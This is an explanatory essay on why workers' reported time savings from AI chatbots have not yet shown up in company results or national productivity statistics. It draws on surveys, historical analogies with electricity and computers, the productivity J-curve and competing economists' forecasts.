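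Workers who report larger time savings do not seem to put the time to better use. Enterprise DNA (2026), an article on a vendor's site, cites a survey by BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. In the survey, 42% of respondents said AI saved them about eight hours a week, roughly seven times the Danish average. Most respondents had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not using it for more strategic work.

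### Shallow use and unchanged routines

A firm counts among the 69% that use AI whether it has rebuilt a department around agents or a few of its staff ask a chatbot to tidy their emails. Spending suggests the second kind of use is more common. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258, about the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription for each employee. Most of the money went on subscriptions, services and training. In Britain, only 4% of businesses that use AI say it has reduced their headcount, and only 7% of organisations have a company-wide strategy for AI, according to The Next Web (2026).

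Employers can increase chatbot use without much difficulty. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff to use it, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. But earnings and recorded hours did not change even in those workplaces, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough to change either.

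Consultants and managers usually blame the gap on unchanged work routines. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days because it waits on four people's desks, and each of them spends an hour on it. If AI halves the time each person spends, the insurer saves two hours of labour, but the customer still waits nearly ten days. To pay claims in two days, the company would have to change who handles them and in what order.

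*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner for personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had achieved. Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter, which hosted the dinner, says that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. This is the weak-link problem from software development, affecting a whole company. Peck also reports that fear of liability holds some companies back. Banks, for example, worry that they will have to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want.

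Most of the people Peck quotes earn money by helping companies reorganise, so they stand to gain from this diagnosis. The diagnosis fits the McKinsey survey, in which the most successful companies had redesigned their workflows, but McKinsey sells the same kind of help.

### Workslop and hidden use

Salvaggio's objection that one worker's saved time can become a colleague's burden applies to "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but has too little substance to be useful. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, popularised the word in September 2025 with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and these recipients estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

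Extra work for colleagues would help explain the gap between personal and company gains. If an employee saves 50 minutes by generating a report with AI, and four colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes working out what it means, the company has lost ten minutes. The employee can still truthfully report a gain, and the colleagues are unlikely to count their lost time as an effect of AI.

The size of the problem is less certain. BetterUp benefits when employers worry about how their staff work together. The respondents also had to guess which documents came from AI, and people probably notice bad AI writing more often than good, which they take for a colleague's own. The survey makes it likely that workslop is common, but it can't show whether workslop cancels a tenth of the time saved or all of it.

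Firms can also miss real time savings when employees hide their use of AI. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, more than half of the employees who used AI at work said they had concealed it. An employee who finishes a day's work by two o'clock has a good reason to keep quiet, because admitting it would probably bring more work instead of a free afternoon. Managers can't reassign time they don't know was saved. Hidden use also biases surveys of executives, who can't credit AI for work they believe their staff did unaided.

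### Firms and sectors with measurable gains

Software development is the clearest exception. Peck, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that AI has changed how software engineers work, though Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished projects.

Between early 2023 and early 2026, profit margins at the seven largest US technology companies rose from around 15% to 25%, while those at the other companies in the S&P 500 share index stayed near 10%. Fortune (2026) reported these figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok's *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026) finds no sign that companies' AI spending has affected profit margins outside technology. In another Apollo note, he expects software companies to benefit first because they can put AI straight into their own products.

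However, margins are a poor measure of how much AI helps its users. Several of the seven companies sell chips, computing or models, so part of the rise in their margins comes from what other companies paid them for AI. Outside technology, a company could save money with AI and still have a flat margin if it passed the savings on to customers or staff.

Baslandze and colleagues provide a more useful comparison of which companies gained revenue per employee. Executives in finance and highly skilled services expected gains of more than 2% in 2026, the largest of any sector. Companies that invested in AI mainly to develop or improve products gained about 0.8 percentage points more in 2025 than similar companies that did not, and so did companies that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Companies that wanted to cut labour costs showed no clear advantage. These are survey correlations, and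 motives explain only a small part of the differences between companies, but they suggest that AI raises revenue mostly where a company puts the time saved into something its customers can see.

In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their organisation's profit to AI and called its impact significant. The group has not grown in a year. Well-run companies are probably better at both making money and reorganising work, so another company might not get the same result by copying them. One study in Europe found that adopting AI raised companies' productivity by 4% without short-term job losses, according to a headline in *Firm Data on AI*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel. That gain is well above what most executives report.

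### From spare minutes to products

Suppose a software company has 100 employees and each of them saves 80 minutes a week, as in the Korean example. Together they save 133 hours a week, which is more than three full-time jobs and enough for a small team to build something new. But each employee saves only about a quarter of an hour a day. To form that team, a manager has to find out who has time to spare, move three people off their present work and share their old tasks among the others. If nobody does this, the spare minutes go into breaks, longer reports and tidier slides, and customers notice almost nothing.

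This is a good explanation for why established companies have launched so little, but it doesn't apply to people who work alone. A solo developer keeps every hour an agent saves, has no colleagues to consult and can start a new app right away.

Established companies also use some of the time saved to build software that outsiders never see. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

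## Is the delay normal for a general-purpose technology?

Companies that have not yet changed how they work may still do so, and the gains that employees report may then show up in the accounts. Economists have seen this with earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds all three features in AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues reach a similar view of generative AI, but add that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

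### Computers and Solow's paradox

Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Messer (2026) notes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that companies invested in computers for another decade before US productivity growth picked up. Growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about ten years.

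Growth in output per hour then fell back to only 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Most people bought a smartphone during those years, so a popular new technology does not always bring faster growth.

Part of the delay with computers occurred because they were a small share of companies' equipment for a long time, so even a high return on them could barely raise national output. The same is true of AI. Messer puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30 to $40 billion, about 0.1% of US output even if American companies did all of it. If every dollar had brought in three, output would have risen by 0.3 or 0.4%, an increase that would be easy to miss in national figures.

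### Electric motors and the factory floor

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David answered Solow with the example of electric motors. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners put machines where the shaft could reach them and built several storeys to keep the shafts short. When a shaft broke, much of the factory stopped.

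Power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts, so the work changed little. The larger gain came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest.

Electrifying American factories took decades. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove their machines, and reaching half took roughly another twenty years. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, says the gains came only when factories were redesigned, after 1914–17. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. David thought owners had been slow partly because it made no financial sense to scrap old buildings that still worked.

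A company that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval has done roughly what factory owners did when they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged.

| Technology | On sale from | Productivity surge | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Business computers | 1950s | Mid-1990s | About 40 years |
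| Personal computers | 1977 | Mid-1990s | About 18 years |
| LLM chatbots | Late 2022 | None yet | 4 years so far |

The lag depends heavily on the chosen start date, as the two rows for computers show. A forecaster can therefore pick a lag of 40 years to support a slow forecast for AI, or 18 years or fewer to support a fast one.

### The productivity J-curve in numbers

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this history into a model in 2021. Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to pay for training, new procedures and better-organised data. Statisticians mostly do not count this spending as investment. While staff do this work, they produce less that the company can sell, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the new routines raise sales, and measured productivity rises above its true level, because statisticians count the extra sales but not the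 earlier work that made them possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a J shape.

A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 of services a year. For two years it takes ten of them off their usual jobs to rebuild claims handling around AI agents. The partly finished changes make everyone 2% more productive in the second year. In the third year the ten return to their usual jobs, and everyone is 6% more productive than at the start.

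| Year | Staff serving customers | Staff reorganising | Recorded output per employee | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $91,800 | $102,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $106,000 | $106,000 |

In the last column, the reorganisers' time is valued at what they would have produced in their usual jobs. By that measure, the insurer never got worse. The official figures would show a 10% fall in the first year and a 15.5% rise in the third, although the real improvement in the third year was 3.9%.

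Even the final 6% overstates the gain from the technology. The reorganisation took about $2 million of work. If the insurer needs 20% of that each year to cover wear and a normal return, $400,000 of the $600,000 in extra yearly output only repays the investment. The remaining $200,000, about 2% of output, is the true gain.

There is some evidence for the dip. Messer cites a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper that found a J-curve among early users of industrial AI, though that is a different technology from chatbots. *KI soll die Produktivität steigern* (Fiedler 2026) describes a German analysis in which the Bertelsmann Stiftung also warns that productivity could fall before it rises.

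The model is a poor fit for most companies today, though. The insurer put a tenth of its staff on reorganisation for two years. Typical real companies have bought chatbot subscriptions and left their routines alone, so they have little hidden investment that could produce gains later. They are better described as not having started down the curve than as being at the bottom of it, and the model does not predict when they will start.

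### US productivity in late 2026

Official US productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 looked like a breakthrough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in output per hour at 3.6%, then revised it on 8 December to 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew while hours worked did not change.

These rates are annualised, so they show what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted. Productivity actually rose about 1.2% over the three months. It rose 2.4% over the whole year, up from the first estimate of 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. So about half of the year's growth came in a single quarter, and the other three quarters averaged an annual pace of about 1.6%.

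Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947, so growth has returned to its long-run norm.

Growth in output per hour also differed a lot between parts of the economy. Over the year, it fell 0.1% in manufacturing and rose 5.0% among nonfinancial corporations. The second figure is the release's strongest support for the view that AI's gains have arrived. But nonfinancial corporations include the technology companies that sell chips and AI services, so we can't tell from this figure whether their customers gained anything.

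Carollo and colleagues think AI has contributed little to productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter would not change the argument about timing. *Understanding AI and productivity*, by the American research group EIG, makes the same argument in more detail. Growth accelerated when AI investment was still tiny and unusually many Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. EIG adds that the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible it becomes that AI is now contributing to it.

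US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so economists have to infer its effect from industry data. Syverson (2026), one of the three economists behind the J-curve, thinks it is too early to be certain that AI has had any economy-wide effect, even though his model would make it easy to explain away weak numbers.

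### Forecasts built from tasks

The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. He forecasts total factor productivity (TFP), output relative to labour and capital together, by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that are profitable to automate, the average cost saving on each, and labour's share of the value produced.

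Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to the two calculations.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
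| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is higher because they use more optimistic values for all four inputs, and multiplying the inputs compounds the differences. In a paper that Anthropic published, Anton Korinek and four co-authors use a similar formula for three scenarios to 2030 and get gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years.

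Acemoglu's forecast dates from 2024, and its 27% cost saving comes from early chatbot experiments such as Noy and Zhang's. If agents raised the saving to 50% and nothing else changed, the productivity gain would be 1.2% over ten years. If they also doubled the share of tasks worth automating, it would be 2.5%, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. That would be hard to detect in national statistics, since the first and second estimates of productivity growth for the year to September 2026 differ by 0.3 points.

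The formula covers only existing tasks that get cheaper. A killer application typically lets people do something they could not do before, so the formula would miss it. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed publication, makes a related distinction. Published estimates of AI's effect range from a few percentage points of GDP over a decade to far more if AI speeds up innovation.

In a Washington Post interview excerpted by MIT News, Acemoglu described "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026 and called agentic models much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. But he kept his low estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, published in June, gives it as about 0.55% over a decade, with AI affecting about 5% of tasks. In a July essay, translated in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he wrote that AI could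 fully replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years, because it is still too unreliable and many organisations would have to change a great deal.

Acemoglu's example in that essay is speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for two decades. He blames corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. The case shows that a technical breakthrough does not produce applications by itself. Whether it applies to LLMs is less clear, because 95% accuracy meant about 15 wrong words on a 300-word page, and few people used the program daily.

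By October he was also warning of much faster change. RIA Novosti's *Нобелевский лауреат предрек уничтожение рынка труда из-за ИИ* (2026) reports an interview with Der Spiegel in which he said that anything close to superintelligence would end the labour market, and that this threat could arise within ten years. This is consistent with the 5% estimate for the same ten years only if he considers near-superintelligence possible but unlikely.

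### Economists and AI insiders

People who work on AI often expect far more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several such forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI, has said the technology could push growth to 10–15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, has described an economy that doubles in size, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of growth of 30% or more.

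The economists Moll and Imas agree with the insiders that AI's abilities are improving very rapidly, but they still think annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is about twice the current rate and would double the size of the economy in 15 years.

They argue that double-digit growth requires five things. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending on what AI automates rather than shift to services that still need humans. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much value. And AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8%. But they are probably not independent.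 If AI automates research, fast automation elsewhere is more likely, so the true chance could be much higher.

The pair have bet that US economic growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. If growth peaked at 12%, they would win the bet, but the article would be wrong.

In Charles Jones's weak-link model, faster coding can add only a limited amount to a company's output, and he applies similar reasoning to whole economies. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era but still expects its effects on growth to be modest for a decade or two.

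Models of this kind treat slow-growing human labour as the main limit on growth. The best reply to them is Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which argues that this limit loosens if companies can build digital workers as they build machines. Coey thinks AI is already becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering. But in that field, more code has not clearly produced more finished projects, which suggests that the digital workers still depend on human ones.

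Better models may not settle the dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups stayed far apart, even with incentives to find common ground, because they start from different beliefs about the world.

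### How well the analogy fits

People have adopted LLMs much faster than they adopted electric motors or computers. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used AI tools by late 2024, a faster pace than personal computers or the internet at the same stage. A company can give its whole staff a chatbot in a week, whereas factory owners took about four decades to get half of their power from electric motors.

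This removes one cause of the old delays, the slow purchase and installation of equipment. If the current delay is normal, reorganisation alone has to explain it, and the comparison with factories gives less reason to expect a long one. A factory owner had to abandon a building, while an insurer that redesigns its claims process has to retrain people, rewrite software and satisfy regulators but can keep its premises. However, adoption may be fast because it involves little change to how work is done.

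Electricity and computers also had popular uses long before they raised productivity. The power stations of 1882 sold light, and VisiCalc appeared two years after the Apple II but some sixteen years before the productivity boom. These precedents, including the lag that Solow observed with computers, explain why national statistics might take decades to show gains, but they give little reason to expect a long wait for popular products. Language models fit the historical pattern well if ChatGPT is their killer application, but poorly if that application is still to come.

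The other weakness is that people can say "it takes time" about any technology that has not produced results. Historians write about motors and computers because those technologies eventually succeeded. Enthusiasts for supersonic air travel could have wrongly made the same argument in 1986, ten years after Concorde entered service.

Still, an early absence of results should not change anybody's mind much. Suppose someone thinks LLMs are equally likely to be a slow-starting general-purpose technology or mostly a convenience. If a slow starter has a 90% chance of showing no effect in the statistics after four years, and a convenience is certain to show none, then four years without a visible effect lower the probability of a slow starter only from 50% to 47%. If a slow starter has only a 30% chance of still showing no effect after twelve years, twelve such years would lower that probability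 to 23%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who hold the delay view need to commit to a date.

### What the delay view predicts, and by when

Messer, who founded an AI company and therefore has an interest in an early date, expects AI to take five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. The table counts Messer's estimate and the two historical lags from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It counts the forecasts of Aghion and Bunel (2024) and Jones (2026) from their years of publication.

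| Basis for the forecast | What should happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Messer | A clear break upwards in measured productivity | Late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Korinek and co-authors, middle scenario | TFP 3.1% higher because of AI | 2030 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP 6.8% higher because of AI | About 2034 |
| The lag for personal computers | A productivity boom | About 2040 |
| Jones | Modest effects on growth until then | 2036 to 2046 |
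| The lag for electric power | A productivity boom | Early 2060s |

If the J-curve is right, companies should spend visibly more staff time on redesigning their work before any boom, and those that do so first should pull away from competitors that only bought subscriptions. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives already expect larger gains, but expectations are weak evidence. The Federal Reserve (2026), in a July note on which indicators to watch, asks whether growth will spread beyond investment in AI itself to jobs and productivity in general. Until it does, a strong quarter may mostly reflect data-centre construction.

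New products should appear much sooner. O'Reilly compares today's chatbots with the web browsers of the 1990s. The first popular browser came out in 1993, and Amazon opened two years later and Google five years later. On that timetable, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, comparable products built on language models should appear between late 2024 and late 2027.
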